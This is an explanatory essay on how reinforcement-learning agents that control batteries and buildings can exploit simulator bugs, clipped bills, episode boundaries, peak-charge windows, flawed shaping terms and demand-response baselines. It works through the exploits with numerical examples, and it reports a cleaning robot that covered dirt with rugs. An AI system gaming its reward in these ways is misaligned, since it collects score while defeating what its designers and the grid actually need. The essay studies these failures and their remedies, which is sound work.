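In October 2022 a participant asked on AIcrowd whether the state of charge should always stay at or below capacity, and suspected a bug. According to AIcrowd, the organisers had corrected a related fault in July. A calculation had used the battery's worn capacity instead of its capacity at the time of the last charge, so a battery filled to its old limit could appear slightly more than full. According to its manual, PLEXOS, a commercial power-system model from Energy Exemplar, can also let the state of charge fall outside the range from 0 to 100 per cent, because it doesn't enforce the limits at every moment.

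A reading above 100 per cent saves money only if the battery delivers the extra energy. Suppose the 10 kWh battery from the earlier example could hold 11 kWh. If the agent pays for the eleventh kWh at the night price, it spends 11 cents and saves 30 cents in the evening, which is ordinary arbitrage with a slightly bigger battery. If the simulator stores all the energy but bills only for energy up to the limit, the eleventh kWh is free, and the agent gains 30 cents a day by overfilling. Nobody has reported an agent doing either in CityLearn.

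### A battery without losses

The error most useful to an agent was in how CityLearn calculated battery discharge. In *The energy balance calculation of battery discharge seems to be mistaken*, james_cheng8 pointed out that CityLearn divided the drop in the state of charge by the battery's efficiency to find the energy delivered, when it should have multiplied. With an efficiency of 0.95 in each direction, sending 5 kWh to the battery stores 4.75 kWh. Discharging it should then deliver about 4.5 kWh, but the division gives 5 kWh. This cancels the charging loss and makes the round-trip efficiency 1, so the agent can profit from any price difference.

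A later poster in the thread read the code and judged it correct. In that poster's test, the stored energy fell by about 3.4 kWh while the battery supplied about 3.2 kWh, as expected when some energy is lost. But the last reply in the thread confirms that there was a bug, which version 1.3.5 fixed. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of CityLearn* also state that earlier versions overestimated the energy balance during discharge. Both accounts can be right if the later poster tested the repaired version.

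Any controller that discharged its battery under the old calculation received some energy it hadn't paid for, but nobody has reported one that discharged in order to get it. According to AIcrowd, version 1.3.5, which corrected the error, came out on 15 August, the day the second phase began. The organisers picked the winners in the third phase, so the error can't have decided the prizes.

When simple_try, in *The discharge curve of the battery is the same as the charging*, asked why the battery's power limits were identical in both directions, the organisers replied that this was a deliberate simplification. An agent can still learn to exploit a deliberate simplification, just as it can a bug, if doing so is profitable. Problems of this kind also occur outside CityLearn. A post on the question-and-answer site Unmet Hours describes a bug in how EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator,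 accounted for a battery's round-trip efficiency.

### Negative cooling and other faults of 2023

The 2023 contest added cooling, hot-water tanks and power cuts, which introduced new faults. AIcrowd's *Important Updates for Phase II of CityLearn Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that in the first phase, CityLearn's rule-based controllers sent negative commands to the cooling device, which made its electricity consumption negative, as though it were a generator. If a house uses 1 kWh for its appliances and -2 kWh for cooling, it appears to export 1 kWh. Because cooling made up much of the demand, the buildings' net consumption turned negative, and so did the scores that depended on it.

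Of the faults in the CityLearn record, this one comes closest to an agent collecting an impossible reward, but the controllers followed fixed rules rather than learned policies. A trained agent would probably choose negative cooling if the simulator allowed it, because the reward is immediate, but this is an inference. The developers added an error check for negative scores in one test version of the software and removed it in the next.

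AIcrowd's *[BUG FIX] Update your environment to CityLearn==2.1b12* (2023) lists three more faults, two of which worked against the agent. One applied the efficiency loss to the energy already in the battery as well as to the energy coming in. If a battery with an efficiency of 0.9 holds 5 kWh and receives 2 kWh more, it should end up with 6.8 kWh, but the faulty calculation gives 6.3 kWh. The other overstated the electricity used when a controller tried to overfill a tank of hot or chilled water. This second fault had been in the code since the first version released for the 2022 contest, and the organisers found it more than a year later, when a participant prompted them to work backwards from the electricity totals.

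The third fault favoured agents that neglected power cuts. Part of the score measured the share of demand that went unserved during a cut, but a faulty version also counted demand from the hours without a cut. If the houses need 30 kWh during a twelve-hour cut and get only half of it, the score for unserved energy should be 0.5. Dividing the missing 15 kWh by the demand of three whole months, say 5,400 kWh, gives 0.003 instead, so keeping the batteries charged for emergencies barely improves the score. The fault was introduced to avoid dividing by zero in runs without any power cuts. Nobody has reported an agent that exploited it, and the organisers announced that they would rerun all the submissions of that phase with the corrected code.

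Participants found or helped to find most of these faults, and they had more reason to report bugs that lowered their scores than bugs that raised them. The record may therefore understate how often agents benefited from faults, although james_cheng8 did report an error that made batteries look better than they were.

### Exports that earned nothing

The 2022 bill had a gap that was there by design. Write $E_h$ for the neighbourhood's net consumption in hour $h$, negative when it exports, $T_h$ for the electricity price and $O_h$ for the carbon emitted per kWh of grid electricity. Nweye and colleagues give the total cost $c$ and the total emissions $g$ as

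$$c = \sum_h \max(0,\, E_h T_h), \qquad g = \sum_h \max(0,\, E_h O_h).$$

In an hour of net export, the cost and emissions terms are both zero, so the neighbourhood receives no money for the electricity and no credit for the emissions it avoids elsewhere.

In *Should There be Negative Counterfactual Carbon Emissions?*, the participant ludwigbald objected that exports earned no carbon credit, assuming at first that they at least earned money. After finding that the code also kept costs from falling below zero, ludwigbald concluded that excess electricity was "simply burned instead of sold to the grid". The organisers had defended the carbon rule as a simplification. They argued that crediting exports properly would require a more detailed model of which power stations reduce their output, and a way to scale up the effect of a single home.

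The rule strongly rewards using solar power within the neighbourhood. If the houses have 4 kWh of spare solar power at noon, exporting it earns nothing, while storing it leaves 3.6 kWh for the evening, which saves €1.08 at an import price of €0.30 per kWh. Since $E_h$ is the total for all the houses, one house's surplus can also cover a neighbour's demand. Storing and sharing solar power are both useful in reality, so a policy trained on this bill may look sensible.

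Under the clipped bill, the agent earns nothing for exports, so it has no incentive to help anyone outside the neighbourhood. Suppose the batteries hold 4 kWh more than the houses need on an evening when the grid is running a plant that costs €0.30 per kWh. Exporting the energy would save €1.20 of generation, and refilling the batteries at the night price of €0.10 per kWh would cost €0.44. The system would gain €0.76, but the agent would lose €0.44, so it keeps the energy. The agent also has no incentive to avoid waste in hours of surplus, because its score is the same whether the electricity reaches another customer or turns into heat.

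The rule does block the trading loops, since an agent can't profit from buying and reselling when sales earn nothing. A designer who removes the clipping has to check the export price for loops again. The carbon credit is easier to restore than the organisers' reply suggests. *SustainGym*, a suite of simulated energy tasks by Yeh, Li and colleagues, lowers a grid battery's reward for the emissions its charging causes and raises it for the emissions its discharging avoids. It uses historical estimates from California of how much emissions rise with each extra kWh of demand, so it doesn't have to simulate every power station's response. Those estimates suit a small change in demand, but would be less reliable for thousands of houses exporting at once.

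### Selling the battery's contents before the episode ends

Energy left in the battery when an episode ends is worthless to the agent unless the reward gives it a value. Suppose a one-day episode starts with the 10 kWh battery full. In the evening the agent discharges all of it at €0.30 per kWh, which adds €3.00 to the day's reward and leaves the battery empty. The next episode starts with a full battery again, so the gains add up to €1,095 over a year. A real house could not earn this way, because its battery would start the second day empty.

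To repeat the sale every day, the owner would have to buy 11.1 kWh each night at €0.10, for €1.11. The real profit is therefore €1.89 a day, or about €690 a year. The agent also learns the wrong behaviour, because a battery that is full at midnight has no room for cheap night electricity. The agent may never practise buying at night, which real arbitrage depends on.

Selling energy at the end of an episode is a derived case, but at least one person has deliberately planned for it. In *Battery controller timestamp information*, Barbe, a participant in a DrivenData battery contest that simulated ten days at a time, asked the organisers to tell the controller when a run would end, because any energy left after the tenth day would be wasted. Barbe learned from the replies that every run had the same length and that participants were free to exploit this. Barbe then considered making the controller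 count its steps so that the battery would be empty at the end. Barbe said the contest might otherwise fail to pick the best controller, because a real battery runs continuously.

Barbe also noticed that leftover charge seemed to carry over to the next run in an old copy of the code. The current version reset the charge to zero. Carrying charge over is realistic when every run is scored, because the energy used in one run was billed in an earlier one. But if the first run is an unscored warm-up, a controller can fill the battery there at no cost and sell the energy in the scored run.

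One remedy is to require the battery to hold the same charge at the end of a period as at the start. GenX, a planning model for power systems, does this by treating the last hour of a period as if it came just before the first. This removes the free energy but also prevents the agent from storing extra energy for the next period. Suppose electricity costs €0.10 per kWh late tonight and will cost €0.50 tomorrow because the wind is about to drop. Storing an extra 5 kWh would cost €0.56 and save €2.50, but an agent that has to end at its starting charge can't do it.

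SustainGym's battery market uses a softer version. Its battery holds 80 MWh, charges or discharges at up to 20 MW, and starts each one-day episode at 40 MWh. Its efficiency is 0.95 in each direction, so those 40 MWh could deliver 38 MWh, worth $1,900 at $50 per MWh. To discourage the agent from profiting by selling this initial charge, Yeh and colleagues add a cost at the last step that pushes the battery back towards its starting level. Every five minutes, the simulated market operator also plans the next three hours, and each plan must return the battery to 40 MWh.

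A penalty of this kind works only if it exceeds what the agent can earn by selling. If the penalty is $100 for each missing MWh, a price spike to $500 per MWh in the last hour makes it profitable once again to empty the battery. A very high penalty brings back the problem of the strict rule. Even with such a penalty, Neves and colleagues' home-battery agents rarely ended a day at their starting charge level.

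Another remedy puts a price on the stored energy. If $E_0$ and $E_T$ are the charge at the start and the end, the designer adds

$$v\,(E_T - E_0)$$

to the final reward, where $v$ is the value of a stored kWh. With $v$ set at 11.1 cents, the cost of replacing a kWh at night, selling the full battery earns €3.00 minus €1.11, the same €1.89 as in honest operation. The trouble lies in choosing $v$, because the true value depends on tomorrow's prices. If the designer sets it at €0.35, a kWh bought at the evening price of €0.30 adds 0.9 kWh to the battery and 31.5 cents to the reward. The agent then fills the battery at the most expensive time of day. The damage is limited, since it can fill the battery only once per episode.

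Longer episodes reduce the problem but don't solve it. In a one-year episode, the opening 10 kWh still adds at most €3.00, less than half a per cent of the €690 that honest trading earns. An earlier edition of the CityLearn Challenge gave agents a single episode of four simulated years in which to learn and be judged. Longer episodes also give an agent fewer fresh starts for the same amount of computing, so it may learn less about unusual starting conditions. An error that builds up over time, like the unrestored battery capacity, has longer to grow before a reset can clear it. CityLearn's developers were still working on episode boundaries in a 2026 test version, for which Ecosyste.ms lists new regression tests and fixes to the handling of the last step.

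### Peak charges and the rest of the month

Bills have boundaries of their own. Many tariffs add a peak charge based on the highest demand in a month, because a network company has to build its lines for the busiest hour. If $D$ is the charge per kW and $n_t$ the power drawn from the grid in hour $t$, the household pays

$$D \max_t\, n_t$$

on top of the price of its energy. Once the household has set a high peak, drawing any amount up to that level adds nothing to the charge.

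Suppose $D$ is €10 per kW and the household normally stays below 4 kW. At night, when the house uses 0.5 kW, an agent can charge the battery at 3.5 kW without raising the peak. On the third of the month, the oven and the car charger run together and demand reaches 8 kW. The peak charge rises from €40 to €80, and for the rest of the month the agent has no reason to stay below 8 kW. It can charge the battery at its full 5 kW in the cheapest hour of every night. If other houses on the street have also had high peaks that month, their batteries may all charge in that same hour and put the kind of load on the line that the charge was meant to prevent.

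The agent also gains by moving heavy use into a month that already has a high peak. If the car needs another fast charge around the end of the month, charging on the last day adds nothing to the peak charge, while waiting until the first of the next month could add €40. Changing the date does not reduce the strain on the lines.

CityLearn's grid score in 2022 had the same kind of window. Half of the score measured hour-to-hour changes in demand, and the other half used the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, calculated separately for twelve "months" of 730 hours. CUFE, the team that came third, built this into its controller. One term in its optimiser penalised planned demand only above the highest level of the previous 730 hours, so it gave no reward for staying further below that peak. Other terms still discouraged sudden changes and expensive imports. The rule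 shows that competent engineers considered the window worth using, but it doesn't show that a learning agent would discover it, because people wrote the rule after studying the score.

Another weakness of the load factor is that an agent can improve it by raising the average as well as by lowering the peak. With an average of 2 kW and a peak of 8 kW, the load factor is 0.25. Wasting another 1 kW around the clock, while keeping the peak at 8 kW, raises it to 0.375. The harm to the cost and emissions scores normally outweighs this gain, but in hours of surplus solar power those scores are zero, so waste improves the load factor without worsening them. The opportunity in CityLearn was probably tiny, because the batteries could waste only the energy lost in charging and discharging, and switching between the two worsened the other half of the grid score.

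Whether a trained agent can exploit a monthly peak charge depends partly on what it observes. If it observes the month's highest demand so far, it can learn to limit demand less once that figure is high. Without this information, it can't tell whether the month already has a high peak, which blocks the exploit but also makes it hard to learn when a new peak would be expensive. If the designer uses one-day episodes and applies the full monthly charge to each, peaks seem about thirty times as expensive as they are.

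Charging for each day's peak separately gives the agent a reason to limit its peak throughout the month. At a thirtieth of the monthly rate, each kW costs 33 cents a day, so each day that peaks at 8 kW instead of 4 kW adds €1.33 to the bill. Under the monthly charge, however, a single such day adds €40. If one extreme evening determines how thick the cable has to be, the daily charge gives the agent too little reason to avoid it.

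## Extra reward terms that teach the wrong lesson

A designer can create a loophole by adding terms to the reward, even when the prices and the simulated battery are correct. Researchers call this reward shaping when the terms are meant to speed up learning. Energy agents often need it because they learn slowly from profit alone.

### Why plain profit makes agents timid

An agent rewarded with profit alone gets a negative reward every time it charges. Wang and Zhang trained their battery agent by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each situation. The table starts at zero. Suppose the agent buys 1 MWh at $40 before it has ever sold any, and each new experience moves an estimate halfway toward the observed result. Its estimate for a full battery is still zero, so the estimate for charging at that price falls to −20. The estimate for waiting is also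 still zero, so the agent prefers to wait. It learns the value of a full battery only if random exploration makes it charge anyway and sell later.

Discounting adds to the problem because most learning algorithms multiply a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per hour, $60 from a sale ten hours later counts as about $21 at the time of purchase, so even a fully trained agent would not buy at $40.

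*Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with British prices from 2017. An agent rewarded for profit apparently failed to learn how to handle the cost of charging. It could also request actions that the battery couldn't carry out, which may have contributed to the failure.

### Rewarding a good price instead of a profit

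Wang and Zhang replaced plain profit with a reward for trading at a better price than usual. Write $\bar p_t$ for a moving average of the price, which they update every hour as

$$\bar p_t = (1-\kappa)\,\bar p_{t-1} + \kappa\, p_t,$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average follows the price. With $c_t$ and $d_t$ again standing for the energy charged and discharged, the new reward is

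$$r_t = (p_t - \bar p_t)(d_t - c_t).$$

Buying 1 MWh at $40 when the average price is $50 now earns 10 points immediately, and selling it at $60 earns another 10. The agent no longer has to wait for the sale to learn that the purchase was good.

They first tested both rewards on 1,500 hours of artificial prices, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Neither agent made a profit in the first 300 hours. The agent rewarded with plain profit traded cautiously, and by the end the agent with the average-price reward had earned 166 per cent more. On real prices from New England, only the agent with the average-price reward made a profit.

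They also compared their agent with a simple threshold-based trading algorithm. With an 8 MWh battery that charged and discharged at 1 MW, the agent made $28,027 and the algorithm made $5,845. These figures show that the agent traded well, but they don't isolate the effect of the new reward.

### What the extra term pays for

The new reward is plain profit, $p_t(d_t - c_t)$, plus an extra term $\bar p_t(c_t - d_t)$. Neither of Wang and Zhang's rewards includes battery losses, so $c_t - d_t$ is simply the change in the state of charge, and the extra term equals

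$$\bar p_t\,(E_{t+1} - E_t).$$

If the average stays constant at $\bar p$, these terms add up to $\bar p\,(E_{T+1} - E_1)$ over an episode of $T$ hours. This is the payment for leftover charge described earlier, with $v = \bar p$, so if the battery ends as full as it began, the total reward equals the profit.

If the average moves, the sum has another part:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar p_t (E_{t+1} - E_t) = \bar p_T E_{T+1} - \bar p_1 E_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (\bar p_{t-1} - \bar p_t)\,E_t.$$

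The last sum is positive when the battery holds energy while the average falls. Suppose an agent buys 1 MWh at $40 when the average is $50, then sells it at $30 when the average is $20. Each trade scores 10 points, so the agent earns 20 points but loses $10. The difference of 30 between its score and its profit equals the $30 fall in the average multiplied by the 1 MWh in the battery.

Sometimes the losing trade has the highest score available, so training does not always lead to a better one. In the example below, a 1 MWh battery starts empty and can charge or discharge fully in an hour, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the average starts at $60.

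| Hour | Price | Moving average | Points for buying | Points for selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $50 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | $32 | $41 | 9 | −9 |
| 3 | $24 | $32.50 | 8.5 | −8.5 |
| 4 | $16.50 | $24.50 | 8 | −8 |
| 5 | $9.50 | $17 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| 6 | $3 | $10 | 7 | −7 |
| 7 | $30 | $20 | −10 | 10 |

The highest-scoring schedule buys in the first hour and sells in the last. It scores 20 points but loses $10. Buying in the sixth hour instead would score 17 points and make a $27 profit.

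A rising average has the opposite effect and discourages good trades. Buying at $40 when the average is $30, then selling at $60 when it has reached $65, makes $20 but scores −15.

These derived cases don't contradict Wang and Zhang's good results. Their artificial prices had no trend, so the average would have stayed fairly close to 0.5 unless $\kappa$ was large. They also describe the average of the New England prices as flat, apart from periodic spikes. Their agent observed only the current price and its own charge, so it couldn't detect a falling average and hold energy in response.

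The agent in *Temporal-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Bidding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has more information. It observes features of the last 32 sets of prices from the Australian electricity market, so it could learn to recognise a falling average. The reward includes profit and adds the average-price term as a bonus with a weight of 10. Ignoring energy losses, the trade that loses $10 would score 190.

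The bonus used by Li, Wang and colleagues also favours wasted energy. It counts the energy bought when the battery charges, but only the smaller amount delivered when it discharges. At a price of $40 and an average of $50, putting 1 MWh into the battery earns about 105 bonus points, and taking it out loses about 95. The round trip also wastes about $4 of electricity, so the agent gains about 6 points overall. A full battery could repeat this for as long as the price stayed $10 below the average. If the price holds steady, the average soon falls to match it, so prices would have to keep falling for the loop to continue. The researchers don't report such behaviour, and their agent beat a conventional optimiser by about 24 per cent.

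### Which extra terms are safe

In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state $s$ a number. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the reward gains

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) assigns each state a number called its potential. It shows that the same policies are best with or without an extra reward term if that term is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Each step adds the potential of the state the agent reaches, and the next step subtracts it, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent can't change the first, and the theorem requires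 the last to be zero when there is no discounting. An extra term of any other form changes the best policy in at least some environments, and the paper traces several known failures of reward shaping to such terms.

Klassen (2016) quotes one of these failures in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. Two researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential based on distance to the goal, the agent would have lost by riding away what it had gained by riding closer.

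For a battery with a constant average price and no discounting, the matching potential is $\Phi = \bar p E$. Wang and Zhang's term then meets the condition except at the end of the episode, where the designer would have to subtract the value of the leftover charge. A moving average breaks the condition at every step because the potential must depend only on the state, and the average keeps changing without being part of their agent's state.

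A changing potential can still be safe if the reward keeps track of the change. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give the version for a potential that varies over time, $\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$. Without discounting, Wang and Zhang's term lacks one piece of it:

$$(\bar p_{t+1} - \bar p_t)\,E_{t+1}.$$

This piece revalues the stored energy whenever the average changes. In the losing trade, it subtracts 30 points, so the score falls from 20 to −10, which matches the agent's actual loss of $10.

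The safe version has a drawback when discounting causes the agent's timidity. The theorem guarantees that correct shaping leaves the best policy under the discounted reward unchanged, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ that policy does not buy at $40 to sell at $60 ten hours later. Under Wang and Zhang's reward, the same trade earns 13.5 points if the average stays at $50, so their agent would accept it. Part of their gain may therefore come from breaking the theorem's condition. A discount factor closer to 1 would be a safer way to encourage such trades.

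If the agent only needs to learn what stored energy is worth, the designer can set its initial value estimates and leave the reward unchanged. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose estimates start at the values of the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping term. If the initial estimate for stored energy is $50 per MWh and there is no discounting, the agent counts its first purchase at $40 as a gain of $10 per MWh. It then corrects the estimate through experience.

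A safe shaping term also doesn't repair a flawed reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot with shaping of the form the theorem allows. The main reward counted the floor squares where a sensor detected no dirt. The agent learned to cover dirt with rugs and never took any dirt to the bin. An agent with a tariff that allows a trading loop would likewise still learn the loop, possibly faster than without shaping.

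### Rewards for using storage

Some designers don't reward profit at all and instead reward signs that the battery is being useful. CityLearn offers a reward that encourages a house to store its solar power before exporting any, and to use stored energy before importing. For a house with one battery, the formula in CityLearn's *Reward Function* becomes

$$r = -\bigl(1 + \operatorname{sign}(n)\, f\bigr)\,|n|,$$

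where $n$ is the net exchange with the grid, positive for imports, and $f$ is the state of charge as a fraction of capacity. Importing with a full battery doubles the penalty, and exporting with a full battery costs nothing.

The formula includes no price, so an agent can score better by using the battery at the wrong time. Suppose a 10 kWh battery holds 5 kWh, and the house needs 5 kWh at five o'clock, when electricity costs €0.15 per kWh, and another 5 kWh at seven, when it costs €0.30. Discharging at five scores −5 and leaves a bill of €1.50. Waiting until seven scores −7.5, because the house imports electricity at five while the battery is half full, but the bill is only €0.75. Multiplying each hour's penalty by that hour's price would make waiting score better here, but discharging at five would still score better if the later price were less than 1.5 times the earlier one.

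The reward can also encourage waste. When solar panels produce more power than the battery can absorb at once, the agent is penalised for exporting the surplus unless the battery is full. It could avoid the penalty by using the surplus to run an unneeded heater. Both cases are derived from the reward function.

*MERLIN* (2023) combines a penalty of this type with electricity price and carbon emissions in its reward. It tested different weights on six simulated buildings and chose between them by measured cost and emissions. The chosen combination gave carbon a weight of zero, yet it produced the lowest emissions of any tested. Comparing total rewards could not have shown this, because changing the weights changes the scale of the reward.

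The winners of the 2021 CityLearn Challenge used an hourly reward as a substitute for low peaks. *Winning the CityLearn Challenge* (2022) gives this reward as minus the cube of net consumption, or zero when the building exports. It penalises high peaks immediately rather than at the end of the month. But if the designer applies it to each house separately, as CityLearn does by default, it can reward changes that don't help the grid. Suppose one house uses 6 kWh at six o'clock and nothing at seven, and its neighbour does the reverse. If their batteries spread each house's demand evenly over both hours, the total penalty falls from 432 to 108, but the neighbourhood still draws 6 kWh in each hour, plus battery losses.

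### The Turin comparison

Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin compared both kinds of reward in *Optimizing Battery Storage Systems in Energy Microgrids*. They simulated a transport hub near Rome with solar panels and a 10 MWh battery that could store solar power but not trade with the grid. One reward was based on earnings. Another was meant to reward battery use that followed the day's price pattern, and penalised leaving the battery idle when it should be in use. Two more combined these two with different weights.

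They report that only the usage reward did better than operating without a battery. Their table labels its figures as earnings, but the figures match their text only if they are costs, so the table below lists them as costs.

| Reward | Result on the test data |
|---|---|
| No battery | €5.724 million |
| Earnings | €5.763 million |
| Earnings plus 100 times usage | €5.733 million |
| Earnings plus 1,000 times usage | €5.745 million |
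| Usage only | €5.628 million |

Ghione and colleagues suspect that the agent barely used the battery because the earnings reward led it to sell as much solar power as possible. Their formula, as printed, supports this. It adds the cost of purchased electricity, the income from sales and the purchase cost avoided by using solar power on site. Every kWh the hub needs is either purchased or supplied on site, so the first and third terms always add up to the same total. The agent can therefore change the reward only through the income from sales, and it sells more when it stores less.

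If the program used this formula, the result is an observed case of specification gaming caused by an arithmetic flaw in the reward. If it entered costs as negative numbers, the formula counted the saving from solar power twice, which should have encouraged battery use. Ghione and colleagues also point to the short training of 515 episodes and to the large earnings rewards, which can make learning unstable. The results also don't follow a clear pattern. Increasing the weight on usage from 100 to 1,000 made the result worse, although usage alone did best.

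An agent could also earn the usage reward without doing anything useful. The reward measures charging as a share of the most the battery can take at that moment. When the battery has room for only 1 kWh, charging that 1 kWh counts as much as charging 2,250 kWh when there is plenty of room. An agent could therefore keep the battery nearly full, release 1 kWh and put it back, and score highly every second step. This exploit is inferred from how the reward is defined, and the trained agent's good result suggests it did something more useful.

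### Penalties and bonuses at the limits

Designers often add a penalty for actions the battery can't perform. In *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control*, such a penalty produced sensible trading, but it also made the agent less likely to fill or empty the battery completely, so part of the capacity went unused. This is an observed side effect, not gaming, because the agent gave up profit that would have counted toward its reward.

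*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling controller whose reward penalises energy use above a target but gives no bonus for using less. The designers set that bonus to zero to avoid a more serious problem, in which an agent could collect it by closing a valve and letting the room become uncomfortable. The comfort penalty can't prevent this by itself, since it stops growing once the temperature is 2°C off. If the two terms have equal weight and the bonus exceeds the largest comfort penalty, closing the valve increases the agent's total reward however hot or cold the room becomes.

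### Rewards written by language models

Designers have begun to let language models write these extra terms. In *RL2*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use one to write penalties that keep a local power network within its safety limits. The model then revises the penalties based on how the agent performs in training and in tests.

*OccuReward* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write rewards for five CityLearn homes over three rounds. The first reward covered only energy goals. In the second round, Gemini revised the reward using the energy results, but the average cost score stayed at 1.218, worse than a rule-based controller's 1.125. In the third round, Gemini also received comfort scores for different groups of occupants, and the cost score fell to 1.179. That is still worse than the rule-based controller, and the improvement is no larger than the variation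 between training runs.

These results alone don't show gaming, because Zaregarizi and Yavari don't publish the agents' scores on Gemini's rewards. They say earlier work on buildings found that scores on rewards written by language models rose while energy results got worse, which would be gaming. However, the only source they cite for this is a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

Their comfort results are also doubtful. They report that satisfaction among elderly women rose from 0.12 to 0.80, based on indoor temperature. But Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, state that the same CityLearn data set doesn't provide indoor air temperatures, so in that experiment they calculated comfort from the outdoor temperature. The agent can't change the weather, so a comfort term based on outdoor temperature adds the same total for every policy and can't teach the agent anything about comfort.

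Another agent in the *PIRS* experiment was rewarded only for low electricity consumption. It used 20 per cent more electricity than the rule-based controller, and its demand changed more than twice as sharply from hour to hour. Because it failed at what its reward measured, this was poor learning and not gaming. Each agent in the experiment had trained for less than six simulated years.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which covers tasks outside energy, describes a procedure that could catch gaming in a reward written by a language model. The procedure briefly trains an agent on each draft and measures both how often it completes the actual task and how much reward it collects. If the agent succeeds too rarely, the language model receives a diagnosis and rewrites the reward. For a battery, the corresponding check would compare the agent's score with its profit, including the value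 of any energy left over, and would flag the trade that scored 20 points but lost $10.

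## Being paid to undo a problem the agent created

Some electricity programmes pay customers to change their consumption. A factory can earn money by using less than usual when supply is short, and a charging company can earn it by dropping a plan that would overload a cable. Nobody can meter consumption that didn't happen, so these payments depend on a baseline, an estimate or declaration of what the customer would have consumed otherwise. An agent that can raise its own baseline can collect the payment by first adding to the problem and then removing what it added.

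### Inflating the baseline

Demand response programmes ask customers to use less electricity for an hour or more when wholesale prices are high or the grid is under strain. Each request is called an event, and customers receive a rebate for every kWh by which they stay below their baseline.

Suppose the baseline is a house's average consumption in the same hour over the last ten ordinary days, a kWh costs €0.20, and the rebate is €1.25 per kWh. The house normally uses 3 kWh in that hour. If it wastes an extra 1 kWh in that hour on each of the ten days, it spends €2.00 and its baseline rises to 4 kWh. At the next event it uses its normal 3 kWh and receives €1.25 for a "reduction" of 1 kWh. If a second event follows soon afterwards, it receives another €1.25 and is €0.50 ahead. The grid gets no relief at either event and has to supply the 10 kWh that the house wasted.

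More generally, write $p$ for the price of a kWh, $r$ for the rebate, $N$ for the number of ordinary days in the average, and $k$ for the number of events that happen while a wasted kWh still counts. Each of those events pays $r/N$ for it, so the waste is profitable when

$$\frac{k\,r}{N} > p.$$

In the example, $k$ has to exceed 1.6, so two events are enough. A longer averaging period does not fix the problem, because it dilutes each day but also keeps each day in the average for longer. If there are $\lambda$ events per ordinary day, about $\lambda N$ of them fall within the period, and the condition becomes $\lambda r > p$, which does not depend on the period's length. At these prices, constant waste is profitable if events come more often than about once every six ordinary days.

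The rules that grid operators actually use can make the trick cheaper. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday baseline rules of three US grid operators. Two of these rules average only the days with the highest consumption, so a customer has to waste energy only on the days that will count. The table applies the prices above to each rule, for a customer whose consumption is otherwise the same every day.

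| Grid operator | Days that count | Cost of raising the baseline by 1 kWh | Events needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (CAISO) | All of the last 10 | €2.00 | 2 |
| New York (NYISO) | Highest 5 of the last 10 | €1.00 | 1 |
| Mid-Atlantic region (PJM) | Highest 4 of the last 5 | €0.80 | 1 |

Wang and Tang treat the customer's choice as a Markov decision process, the framework that underlies reinforcement learning. The state contains the consumption on recent ordinary days and whether today is an event day. The action is today's consumption, and the reward is the value of the electricity to the customer, minus its price, plus any rebate. They prove that a customer following the most profitable policy uses no less than normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on event days. This is because using more on an ordinary day can only raise later rebates, so an extra kWh is worth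 slightly more than the comfort it brings. They also mention a stadium that switched on all its lights in the daytime to earn larger rebates.

An operator can't solve this just by setting baselines low. Wang and Tang show that a customer makes a real cut only if the baseline is above a certain threshold. Suppose the house could cut its use from 3 kWh to 1 kWh during an event, and the discomfort would outweigh the saving on its bill by €1.50. The rebate covers that difference only if the baseline is at least 2.2 kWh. If the operator sets it at 2 kWh, the house doesn't cut its use and the grid loses a real reduction of 2 kWh.

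Inflating the baseline is much cheaper with a battery because most of the extra energy can be used later. The house battery from the earlier sections could charge an extra 1 kWh in the measured hour and return 0.9 kWh later in the day, which saves €0.18 and cuts the daily cost from 20 cents to 2. Even with battery wear at 7.5 cents per kWh delivered, ten days cost about 88 cents, less than the €1.25 paid for a single event.

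Wang and Tang derive these policies by dynamic programming, which calculates the best action backwards from the last day, not by training an agent. A learning agent might easily miss the exploit. In a simulator with one-day episodes, the cost of raising the baseline and the rebate that repays it fall in different episodes, so the agent would learn only that the extra consumption loses money. A designer who lengthens the episodes to teach better battery management could also make the exploit learnable.

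### Rebates for reductions that nobody made

A baseline can also be too high without anyone having inflated it. Zhou, Balandat and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response*, study companies that recruit households and sell their combined reductions to the Californian market. If $\hat x$ is a household's baseline, $x$ its measured consumption and $\bar x$ what it would have consumed without the event, the reduction that earns money is

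$$\hat x - x = (\hat x - \bar x) + (\bar x - x).$$

The first part is a forecasting error, which Zhou and colleagues call a virtual reduction, and the second is a real reduction. Using consumption data from Californian homes and the state's ten-day rule, they show that companies are paid for virtual reductions and that more accurate baselines shrink them.

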